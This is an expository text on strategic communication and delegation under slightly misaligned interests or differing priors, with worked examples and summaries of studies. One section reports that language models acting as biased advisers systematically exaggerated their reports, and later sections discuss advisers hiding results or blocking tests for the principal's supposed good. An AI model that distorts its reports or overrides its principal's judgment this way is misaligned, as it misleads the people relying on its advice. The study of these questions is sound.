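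Delegation works only if the operator cannot change the inspector's setting afterwards. Otherwise, the operator would subtract *b* from the setting to recover the true level, the inspector would foresee this and choose a higher setting, and the pair would be back in the original game. The operator can still safely impose a fixed ceiling. If the inspector may choose any setting up to 1 − *b*, the operator's loss falls from *b*² to *b*² − 4*b*³/3, or from 0.01 to 0.0087 when the bias is 0.1.

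### When closer interests make advice worse

The adviser's bias may differ from state to state. Francesc Dilmé showed in 2022 that when it does, bringing the adviser's interests closer to the principal's in some states can make communication worse.

For example, suppose a cautious inspector wants the operator to treat extreme levels as less extreme. When the level is *t*, the inspector prefers a setting of *t* + 0.1(1 − 2*t*), which is 0.1 when the tank is empty and 0.9 when it is full. The best equilibrium has three intervals, with widths of 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27, and the operator loses 0.0112. Now suppose the inspector agrees with the operator about every level above one half but keeps the same bias below it. The best equilibrium still has three intervals, but their widths are 0.14, 0.43 and 0.43, and the operator's loss rises to 0.0134.

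Each interval differs in width from the one below it by four times the bias at their boundary. The intervals therefore widen at low levels, where the cautious inspector's bias is upward, and narrow at high levels, where it is downward. Without the downward bias, the top interval is as wide as the one below it.

### How learning programs give biased advice

In the experiment by Condorelli and Furlan described earlier, two learning programs played a version of this game with six possible numbers, spaced 0.2 apart. The gaps between the numbers protect honest communication. An adviser with a bias of at most 0.1 would rather have the principal choose the true number than the next one up, so full revelation remains an equilibrium. For larger biases, the condition on neighbouring intervals gives these best equilibria:

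| Bias | How the adviser groups the six numbers | Principal's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | Each number separate | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | Lowest one, next two, top three | 0.017 |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Lowest two, top four | 0.037 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | Lowest one, top five | 0.067 |
| Above 0.3 | All six together | 0.117 |

When the bias was between 0.1 and 0.3, the programs settled on the best equilibrium or the second best. They tended to reach the second best when the bias was large enough that the adviser's payoff was nearly the same in both.

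They did less well when the bias was small but not zero. At a bias of about 0.05 they had already fallen to the equilibrium in the second row, where they lost 0.017, all of which they could have avoided according to the theory.

### Language models that exaggerate

Language models start with words and numbers that already have meanings, and they behave quite differently. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, 2026) gave the role of the inspector to four models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. Each prompt stated the true level, the bias and the payoff rule, and the model sent one message. The researchers collected 12,000 messages and estimated what a principal familiar with each model's habits could infer from them.

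They measured how informative the messages were by the share of uncertainty about the level that the messages removed, from 0 per cent for babbling to 100 per cent for full revelation.

| Bias | Information revealed by the models | Information in the best equilibrium | Principal's loss with the models | Loss in the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94% | 53% | 0.0017 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 89% | 33% | 0.0010 | 0.0132 |
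| 0.08 | 83% | 22% | 0.0035 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 78% | 18% | 0.0103 | 0.0352 |

The models thus revealed between 1.8 and 4.2 times as much as the best equilibrium allows, but this result depends on the measure used. The researchers had planned to rely mainly on the number of distinct intervals in the messages, which they estimated at about two at every bias. By that measure, the models did not reveal too much. They argue that this method is unsuited to the models' behaviour because it represents a nearly straight line by a few steps.

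The models mostly reported the true level, *t*, plus the bias. With a bias of 0.08, for example, the average report was close to 0.077 + 0.968*t*. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or that honesty mattered, made almost no difference.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues describe this as excess truthfulness, but a report of *t* + *b* is false. It is also what a selfish adviser should tell a listener who believes every number, because that listener would set the pump for *t* + *b*, as the adviser would, and lose *b*². A listener who knows about the exaggeration can subtract *b* and lose almost nothing, but an adviser who expected this would report *t* + 2*b*, and so on. The models played once, with no listener to react to, so the experiment can't show whether they would keep increasing the exaggeration in this way.

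Not all of the models understood the game, either. When the researchers asked which action each side would prefer, Claude answered correctly 15 times out of 15, GPT-4o 13 times, Gemini 10 times and Llama once. Llama may have been repeating the number in the prompt.

Condorelli and Furlan note that human advisers in laboratory versions of the game, like the language models, usually reveal more than the best equilibrium predicts.

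### When an extra dollar undoes coordination

In the tank model, halving a small bias roughly halves the loss, but coordination can be far more sensitive to small differences in interests. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) studies games in which two players win money if they choose the same label. Obvious labels coordinated people well when the players' payoffs were equal, but lost much of their effect when the payoffs differed even very slightly.

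The *Web Appendix to “The Power of Focal Points is Limited”* gives the instructions for a game in which each student chose X or Y and won money only if an anonymous classmate chose the same letter. In the equal version, each got $5 for a match on either letter. In the unequal version, a match on X paid player 1 $5 and player 2 $6, and a match on Y reversed those amounts.

*Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games* (Parravano and Poulsen, 2015) reports that 76 per cent of the students chose X when payoffs were equal, so two students picked at random would match 64 per cent of the time. With unequal payoffs, only 33 per cent of player 1s chose X, compared with 61 per cent of player 2s. Each side leaned towards the letter that paid it more, and the chance of a match fell to 46 per cent, below the 50 per cent they would get by tossing coins.

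Perhaps the students didn't think hard because so little money was at stake. Parravano and Poulsen tested this with 288 students at the University of East Anglia, who chose between slips of paper marked A and B.

| Payoffs for a match | Share choosing A | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| £0.50 each | 85% | 75% |
| £5 each | 83% | 72% |
| £15 each | 98% | 96% |
| £0.50 for one, £0.60 for the other | 50% | 50% |
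| £5 for one, £6 for the other | 46% | 50% |
| £15 for one, £18 for the other | 50% | 50% |

Raising the stakes to £15 made coordination almost perfect when the payoffs were equal, but had no effect when they were unequal. With £15 each, the students' average winnings implied by these figures are £14.37. Raising one player's prize to £18 adds money to every match, yet average winnings fall to about £8.20. Even a player who always got the smaller prize would have won more if both had chosen A.

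Parravano and Poulsen suggest that unequal payoffs make people think as individuals rather than as a team. Players may stop noticing the labels, or notice them but doubt that the other player will act on them. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If doubt is the cause, neither player needs to care much about the extra pound, as long as each suspects that the other does.

### Nearly identical payoffs and nearly the worst outcome

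The students could at least have coordinated on A, because that was still an equilibrium. In other games, a slight difference in payoffs removes every good equilibrium.

Suppose two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower of the two. They are a team, and their best plan is for both to say 100. Now suppose that when the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one also gets a bonus of 2 and the other loses 2. If both plan to say 100, either can get 101 by switching to 99. If both plan to say 99, either can gain by switching to 98, and so on down to 2. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to say 2, although their payoffs never differ by more than 4. Economists call this game the Traveller's Dilemma.

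*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses games of this kind to study principals who each hand their decisions to an agent, such as an AI assistant. In one example, each agent has exactly its principal's preferences and always makes a best reply, and the agents' preferences are nearly identical. As the number of available actions grows, the differences between the agents' preferences shrink towards zero, but the principals' loss at the only equilibrium approaches 100 per cent of the possible payoff.

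The same paper also proves that as the players' preferences converge, the best outcome available to the group comes closer to giving everyone their favourite outcome. Near-agreement therefore guarantees that a good outcome exists, but not that the players will reach it. Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes each and found that the principals' average payoff rose steadily as the agents' preferences became more alike. They deliberately built the Traveller's Dilemma example as a worst case.

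Real players might not follow the reasoning to the end, either. Against someone who names a number at random, the best reply is 96 or 97. To settle on 2, each player has to expect the other to carry out the whole chain of undercutting.

### What changes if one side commits first

In the Traveller's Dilemma, a player who could make a binding announcement would say 100. The other would reply with 99, so the first would get 97 and the second 101, instead of 2 each. Commitment gives this kind of protection in any game where the players' payoffs are close. Suppose the principal's and the agent's payoffs never differ by more than ε, the principal's best possible expected payoff is *V*, and the agent commits to a strategy before the principal replies.

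1. The agent could commit to its part of the principal's best plan. The principal would reply with the other part and get *V*, so the agent would get at least *V* − ε.
2. The agent commits to something else only if it gets at least as much that way. The principal's payoff is within ε of the agent's, so the principal gets at least *V* − 2ε.

A similar argument applies if the principal commits first. In the tank example, an inspector who could commit would choose to report honestly, and the operator's loss would fall to zero.

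Sarıtas, Gezici and Yüksel (2019), in *Hypothesis Testing under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Signaling Game*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, a sender transmits one of two signals through a noisy channel, and a receiver decides which state holds. They find that an informative equilibrium survives small differences in payoffs or prior beliefs when both sides choose at once, but that a small difference can make the sender convey nothing when the sender commits first.

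Suppose a sensor in a machine sends a voltage to a control room, which sounds an alarm if the reading is high enough. The machine has a fault on one day in ten, and the control room loses 1 from either a missed fault or a false alarm. If the sensor's designer has the same payoffs as the control room, the designer should make the voltages for "fault" and "no fault" as different as the power supply allows.

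If the designer takes the alarm threshold as given, this stays true however the designer weighs the two kinds of error, because a higher voltage on faulty days reduces missed faults and a lower one on normal days reduces false alarms. But a designer who commits first must account for the control room adjusting its threshold to the signal. If the signal is useless, the control room never sounds the alarm, which suits a designer who particularly dislikes false alarms.

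How far interests must differ before the signal becomes useless depends on the signal's strength. If the voltages can differ by one standard deviation of the noise, the designer will choose a useless signal only if false alarms cost the designer at least 42 per cent more than they cost the control room. If the voltages can differ by only half a standard deviation, 11 per cent is enough. For any given strength, however, a sufficiently small difference in interests leaves the signal as informative as before, so the equilibrium is less fragile than Sarıtas and colleagues' conclusion implies. It is also most fragile when the signal is weak and therefore least valuable. With the weaker signal, the control room would detect only about one fault in 59,000 even if the designer shared its interests exactly.

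### A loyal adviser who fears looking disloyal

An adviser may also share the principal's interests exactly without the principal knowing it. Stephen Morris analysed this situation in *Political Correctness* (2001). In his model, such an adviser may lie to avoid looking like one whose interests differ.

Suppose a client asks a surveyor whether a roof is sound or rotten, and both are equally likely. The client chooses how much of the roof to replace, from 0 to 1, and loses the square of the distance from the right amount. Half of all surveyors are honest and want exactly what the client wants. The other half earn commission from builders and always say "rotten". The client can't tell them apart. Before the client learns the truth about the roof, the same surveyor will inspect the foundations, which are also equally likely to be sound or rotten.

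If honest surveyors tell the truth, a client who hears "sound" believes it completely and replaces nothing, because only an honest surveyor ever says it. On hearing "rotten", the client thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the roof is rotten and replaces 2/3 of it. The client's confidence that the surveyor is honest also falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

Now consider an honest surveyor who has found a rotten roof.

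- Saying "rotten" costs the client 1/9 on the roof, because the client replaces too little of it. Saying "sound" costs the client 1. The lie therefore costs 0.89 more today.
- After the truth, a client who hears that the foundations are rotten will replace only 60 per cent of them. This happens half the time and costs 0.16, so the average cost is 0.08. After the lie, the client would trust the surveyor completely, and the cost would be zero.

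If the foundations matter more than about 11 times as much as the roof, the honest surveyor should lie for the client's own good. But every honest surveyor will reason this way and call every roof sound, so the client will learn nothing about the roof from either answer.

Letting the client discover the truth about the roof before the next inspection would help only a little. A surveyor who wrongly called it sound would seem to have made an honest mistake, because corrupt surveyors never say "sound". If honest mistakes are possible but rare, the surveyor still gains by lying once the foundations matter about 16 times as much as the roof.

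In this simplified example, the honest surveyors' lies even help the client, because they expose the surveyors who take commission. If the foundations matter 12 times as much as the roof, the client's total expected loss is 1.97 when honest surveyors tell the truth and 1.75 when they always say "sound". In Morris's model, biased advisers also care about being believed later. If the surveyors who take commission also call every roof sound, the client learns nothing about the roof or the surveyor, and the loss rises to 2.25. Morris shows that if advisers care enough about their reputation, their early advice conveys no information.

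## Partners with the same payoff and different prior beliefs

The night baker who expected few weddings wanted exactly what the owner wanted, and the owner had no reason to doubt it. They still disagreed about what to bake, because each was maximising a different expectation. If partner *i* holds the prior p_i, that partner's objective is

V_i(σ) = Σ_ω p_i(ω) · u(σ_1(η_1(ω)), σ_2(η_2(ω)), ω)

The payoff u is the same for both partners, but V_1 and V_2 differ, so they are no longer a team.

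We can also describe the disagreement as a difference in payoffs. Alonso and Câmara (2016) point out in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* that someone with a different prior behaves like someone who shares the other person's prior but weights the payoff in each state by the ratio of his own probability for that state to the other person's. The baker expected weddings on one day in ten and the owner on one day in two, so the baker acted like someone who agreed with the owner about weddings but counted wedding profits at a fifth of their value and ordinary profits at 1.8 times theirs. Alonso and Câmara add that these reweighted payoffs are often hard to interpret in economic terms, and someone who saw only the baker's would not guess that he was loyal to the owner.

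### Who commits first

Başar (1985), in *An Equilibrium Theory for Multiperson Decision Making with Multiple Probabilistic Models*, analyzed teams with quadratic payoffs whose members have different priors. When the members share a prior, the best plan is the same whether they choose their rules together or one announces a rule and the other replies. Başar showed that this no longer holds when the priors differ.

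The two branch managers who share a warehouse can illustrate this. Let q be 0.5, and suppose that manager 1 thinks the two branches' demands are independent while manager 2 thinks they have a correlation of 0.8. Each knows what the other believes, but neither changes their mind because of it.

| | Manager 1's rule | Manager 2's rule | Profit expected by manager 1 | Profit expected by manager 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
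| Both choose at once | x₁ | 0.60·x₂ | 1.84 | 1.36 |
| Manager 1 commits first | 0.86·x₁ | 0.66·x₂ | 1.86 | 1.41 |

Manager 2 holds back because he expects both branches to be busy on the same days. Manager 1 thinks this is a mistake. If she can commit first, she holds back a little herself so that he will hold back less, and both expect to gain from this. If they shared a prior, whether his or hers, committing first would change nothing.

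The rules in this example are linear because the managers agree about how much each branch's demand varies. If they disagreed about that too, and all the quantities were normally distributed, the rules would still be linear when both managers chose at once. But if one committed first, her best rule would generally be nonlinear, because she would have to account for how likely each observation is under both priors, and the ratio of two normal curves with different variances changes from one observation to the next. Başar describes this as the first case of its kind in which the only solution was nonlinear.

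A partner who commits first also has to know the other's prior to predict his reply. Partners who respond to each other's latest rule need to know only their own priors, but when those priors differ, this process does not always converge.

### A difference of opinion as a bias

Suppose a town council (the principal) is building a flood wall and wants its height to match that of the worst flood the town will face. The council and its engineer (the adviser) have the same loss, the square of the error in metres. Before seeing any evidence, the council expects a worst flood of μ_P = 3.0 metres and the engineer expects μ_A = 3.2 metres. Both priors are normal with the same variance.

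A survey then gives an estimate *s*, which is the true height plus normally distributed noise. By the usual rule for combining normal estimates, each side's new best guess is a weighted average of the survey and its own prior mean:

council: w·s + (1 − w)·μ_P

engineer: w·s + (1 − w)·μ_A

The weight *w* is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the noise variance. It is the same for both, so after any survey result their preferred heights differ by

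(1 − w)(μ_A − μ_P)

With w = 0.75, the gap of 0.2 metres shrinks to 0.05 metres. If the survey gives 3.6 metres, the council wants a wall of 3.45 metres and the engineer wants one of 3.50. The remaining gap works like the bias *b* of an adviser with different interests, but it shrinks as the evidence improves. A survey with w = 0.95 would reduce it to 0.01 metres, and a perfect survey would remove it.

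An adviser who observes the state itself therefore has no reason to distort the report, whatever the two sides believed beforehand. Kazıklı, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021) prove in *Quadratic Signaling with Prior Mismatch at an Encoder and Decoder* that cheap talk can then be fully informative, as long as the two sides agree on which states are possible. The biased inspector of the storage tank also knew the exact level, but could never report it exactly in equilibrium.

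### An adviser who has to look for the evidence

In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) ask whether a principal should want an adviser who disagrees. The adviser has to work to find evidence, and more effort makes success more likely. The adviser can hide a result but can't falsify one, and the principal can't tell whether a silent adviser found nothing or is hiding something. The principal can't pay for effort or results.

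If the adviser's effort were fixed, a like-minded adviser would be best, because anyone else hides some results. Suppose the council thinks the engineer has an even chance of completing the survey, and both priors have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. In equilibrium, the engineer hides results between about 2.86 and 2.99 metres. After a result of 2.95, for example, she wants a wall of 3.01 metres. The council will build 2.96 metres if she reports the result and 2.99 if she doesn't, so she hides it. But she reports a result of 2.80, because silence would lead to a wall that even she thinks is too high.

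When the council hears nothing, it builds slightly below the 3.0 metres it would otherwise have chosen, because the engineer may be hiding a low result. Che and Kartik call this the prejudicial effect.

An adviser who disagrees also works harder, for two reasons. One is the persuasion motive. The engineer thinks that without a survey the council will build 0.2 metres too low, and that with one the gap will shrink to 0.05. If the council were certain to see the result, a survey would be worth

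0.75 × 0.3² + (0.2² − 0.05²) = 0.0675 + 0.0375 = 0.105

to her. The 0.0675 is the value of knowing more about floods, which a like-minded engineer would also gain. The 0.0375 comes from bringing the council round. Her other motive is to avoid prejudice, since a result she can show spares her the council's suspicion. In this example it adds only about 0.003.

To see how this affects the council, suppose the cost of the engineer's effort rises with the square of her chance of success, at a rate that makes the engineer who disagrees succeed half the time.

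| Engineer | Who decides | Chance of a survey result | Council's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Council | 0 | 0.090 |
| Expects 3.0 metres | Council | 31% | 0.069 |
| Expects 3.2 metres | Council | 50% | 0.057 |
| Expects 3.2 metres | Engineer | 31% | 0.097 |

The council loses only about 0.0003 from the hidden results. Che and Kartik prove that some difference of opinion is always better than none in their model. Halving a small disagreement cuts the persuasion motive to a quarter but the loss from hidden results to about an eighth, so a small enough disagreement always does more good than harm.

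Letting the engineer decide would remove both of her extra motives. She could build 3.2 metres without a survey, and would be no more eager to do one than a like-minded engineer. In the tank example it was best to let a slightly biased adviser decide, but that adviser already had the information.

A difference in payoffs does not have the same benefit. An engineer who shared the council's forecast but liked walls 5 centimetres higher would hide the same results for any given chance of success, but she would not expect a survey to move the council towards her, so she would have no motive to persuade it. The two kinds of difference can also cancel out. An engineer who expected 3.2 metres but liked walls 5 centimetres lower would agree with the council after every survey and hide nothing, yet she would still work harder than a like-minded engineer.

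Che and Kartik suggest that courts show the same effect, and report that majority opinions of the US Supreme Court tend to be longer when more judges dissent. This pattern fits the persuasion motive, but hard cases might produce both long opinions and dissent.

### How far the benefit of disagreement extends

The advantage depends on the engineer's effort counting as a loss only to her. She and the council share only the payoff from the wall, so a like-minded engineer works less than the council would like. If the council also counted her effort as a loss, its total loss would be 0.079 with the like-minded engineer and 0.084 with the one who disagrees. Disagreement helps here because it offsets a conflict of interest over effort, which a true team would not have.

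Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues object in *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) that Che and Kartik's adviser can choose only how hard to search for one kind of evidence. An adviser who could choose what to investigate might try to be more persuasive by looking for different evidence rather than more of it.

They propose another reason to hire someone with a different opinion, which is that people who are unsure investigate more. Suppose a president is 80 per cent sure that one of two policies is right, and the right policy is worth 1 to everyone. A minister can find out which is right, but investigating lowers the minister's own payoff by 0.3. A minister who agrees with the president expects 0.8 without investigating and 0.7 with it, so does not investigate. A minister who thinks the odds are even expects only 0.5 without investigating and 0.7 with it, so investigates. By the president's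 estimate, hiring the undecided minister raises the president's expected payoff from 0.8 to 1.

In their full model, the minister can also choose what to find out, and an undecided minister makes some choices the president would not. The best minister then leans the same way as the president, but less strongly. It makes no difference whether that minister decides or only recommends, whereas Che and Kartik's adviser loses motivation when given the power to decide.

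### Why each side expects the evidence to help

The engineer and the council each expect a survey to move the other closer to their own view. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that this is a general feature of Bayesian reasoning. Suppose Anne thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that an old bridge is safe and Bob thinks there is a 40 per cent chance. They agree on how often a test of the bridge gives the right answer.

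| Accuracy of the test | Where Anne expects Bob to end up, on average | Where Bob expects Anne to end up, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 40% | 80% |
| 75% | 50% | 73% |
| 90% | 65% | 59% |
| 100% | 80% | 40% |

Nobody can expect evidence to change their own opinion on average, because if they did, they should change it now. But Anne thinks a favourable result is more likely than Bob does, so she expects the evidence to move his opinion toward hers, and he expects it to move hers toward his. Kartik and colleagues prove that, with two possible states, a more informative test always increases the change each expects in the other's opinion. With more states, the result needs further conditions.

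A single test result can still widen the gap between the partners' beliefs. If one is 99 per cent sure that the bridge is safe and the other is 90 per cent sure, an unfavourable result from a test that is right 90 per cent of the time leaves them 92 and 50 per cent sure.

### Choosing what the other will learn

Someone who can choose which test to run can exploit differences in prior beliefs. In Alonso and Câmara's main example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work as hard as possible on a project, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects from it. The benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50.

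The bureaucrat initially expects a benefit of 1.7 and sets his effort to match. The politician expects a benefit of only 1.1, so she would lose by revealing the true one. Her best choice is a pilot study that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5, and if it isn't, his effort rises to 1.83. The politician thinks effort has a 90 per cent chance of rising, so she expects it to average 1.8, while the bureaucrat puts the chance at 60 per cent and expects no change on average. Alonso and Câmara prove that when there are at least three states and the other person acts on an expected value, as here, some study of this kind is worthwhile for almost every pair of priors.

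This politician cares only about effort, so the two don't share a payoff. Partners who share one would both choose a free test that revealed everything, since each would expect it to lead to the best action in every state. But they can disagree about an imperfect test. Suppose the council will build its wall on old foundations only if it thinks they are probably sound, and the council and the engineer each get 1 if it makes the right choice. The council thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the foundations are sound, and the engineer thinks the chance is 95 per cent. A test that is right 70 per cent of the time is available.

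| | Council's expected payoff | Engineer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No test, and the council builds | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Test, and the council follows it | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The engineer would like to prevent the test. Free information can't hurt a team that plays its best plan, but here the council would act on an unfavourable result that the engineer thinks it should ignore.

### Letting a partner fail

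A principal can also persuade an agent by deferring to him. *Experimentation and Persuasion in Political Organizations* (Hirsch 2016) models a principal and an agent who share a goal but disagree about which policy will achieve it. The principal often defers to the agent because he works harder on a policy he believes in. Sometimes she lets him try a policy she is sure is wrong, so that its failure will change his mind.

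A simple example shows how this can be worthwhile. Exactly one of two policies, A and B, can work, and it succeeds only if the agent makes an effort, which lowers his payoff by 0.3 a year. Success is worth 1 a year to each of them. The principal is sure that B is the policy that can work, while the agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that A is.

- If she orders B, he expects only 0.2 from his effort and doesn't try. B fails, he learns nothing, and the same thing happens the next year.
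- If she allows A, he tries and it fails. He concludes that B must be right and works on it the next year, when it succeeds.

By her reckoning, giving way earns 1 over the two years and insisting earns nothing.

The plan depends on failure being convincing. Suppose the right policy, properly carried out, works only 60 per cent of the time. After one failure, the agent thinks there is a 38 per cent chance that B is right. That is still too low to make effort on B worthwhile, so the agent would need to see a second failure.

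*Why political disagreements over how the world works may be easier to solve* (2016) discusses widespread speculation that John Boehner, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, let Tea Party Republicans shut down the government to show them that it was futile. If so, the strategy may have backfired, because they came out of the shutdown bolder. Hirsch suggests that Boehner and the Tea Party Republicans may have had different goals, in which case no failure would have persuaded them. People with different goals may also sabotage a trial, so Hirsch expects more experimentation where the disagreement is about beliefs.

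### Is the adviser manipulating the principal?

Everything the engineer does is meant to give the town the right wall, but the council's expected payoff depends on whose prior we use to calculate it. Preventing the test of the foundations raises that payoff under her prior and lowers it under the council's.

One way to judge such conduct is by whether the principal would have approved of it in advance. In a team, the principal would always approve of the best plan, including the one in which an assistant filters a list of software versions. The council would also approve of the engineer's extra work on the survey, since it judges the results by its own prior and expects to gain from them. It would not approve of preventing the test, or of hiding a survey result, even though it expects the engineer to hide results sometimes and allows for this. The council might still hire her knowing about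 the habit, because an engineer who shared its prior would find less, but it would prefer that she put in the same effort and report every result.

An adviser who knows more than the principal has a better defence for not recommending the best option. In *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests*, Ballyk (2025) tested advisers who knew which of three options was best and had the same payoff as their listener. The listener started with option 1 and lost more the further the chosen option was from the best one. The listener knew the advice might come from a computer that always recommended option 3, so had reason to reject that recommendation. An adviser who knew that option 3 was best therefore did better by recommending option 2, which the listener would accept.

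In the first round, only 21 per cent of advisers shaded their advice in this way, while 63 per cent always told the truth. After 20 rounds, the share who shaded their advice had risen to 45 per cent. The share was 78 per cent when advisers could choose separate advice for a listener who would reject option 3. Ballyk concludes that most advisers had failed to think about how listeners would respond, and were not held back by a dislike of lying.

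Those advisers knew which option was best and misstated the truth to move the listener closer to it. The engineer lacks that knowledge and has seen the same evidence about the foundations as the council, so if she prevents the test, she is replacing the council's opinion with her own.

### Must rational partners agree?

A common reply is that rational people who want the same thing should not keep disagreeing. This reply relies on a theorem Robert Aumann published in 1976. If two people have the same prior, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal.

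1. Take the smallest set of states that is common knowledge between Anne and Bob. It consists of whole cells of Anne's partition, and also of whole cells of Bob's.
2. Anne's estimate is common knowledge, so it must be the same in each of her cells in this set. It therefore equals the event's probability given the whole set.
3. The same is true of Bob's estimate. With a single prior there is only one such probability, so the two estimates are equal.

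John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that people can reach this point just by repeatedly telling each other their latest estimates, if there are finitely many possible observations.

For example, someone draws a card numbered from 1 to 9, and Anne and Bob want to know the chance that it is a 3 or a 4. Anne learns which of the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 contains the card. Bob learns which of the groups 1–4, 5–8 and 9 contains it. The card is a 1.

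- Anne says 1/3, which she would also have said if the card were in 4–6.
- Bob says 1/2, which tells her that it is in 1–4.
- Anne says 1/3 again. If the card were the 4, she would now know it, so Bob rules out the 4 and changes his estimate to 1/3.

The partners agree without either saying what they saw, so they may not have pooled everything they know. If each tosses a coin in private, both will put the chance that the coins match at 1/2 and have nothing more to say, even though together they know the answer.

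Now suppose Bob thinks that the 3 is twice as likely as any other card, and Anne knows that he thinks so. Bob's opening estimate is 3/5 instead of 1/2, and the conversation again ends with both knowing that the card is a 1, 2 or 3. Anne's estimate is then 1/3 and Bob's is 1/2. They reason perfectly and have the same information, but the last step of Aumann's proof fails because their priors differ.

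The theorem therefore shows that people who openly disagree, and reason correctly, must have different priors, but not that different priors are irrational. Alonso and Câmara, following the economist Eric Van den Steen, note that Bayesian theory prescribes how to revise beliefs but gives little guidance on which ones to start with. Defenders of the common prior reply that people's opinions differ because their experiences differ, and that the model should treat those experiences as information. Ilinov and colleagues accept that such a model might reproduce their results, but they avoid it because the minister would then also learn something from having been chosen.

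The two accounts predict different reactions to an opinion given without its evidence. If the council and the engineer had a common prior, her forecast of 3.2 metres would be evidence that she had seen something the council had not, and the council should raise its own forecast on hearing it. If they have both read the same flood records and still differ, her forecast gives the council no reason to change its own, and they will need the survey.
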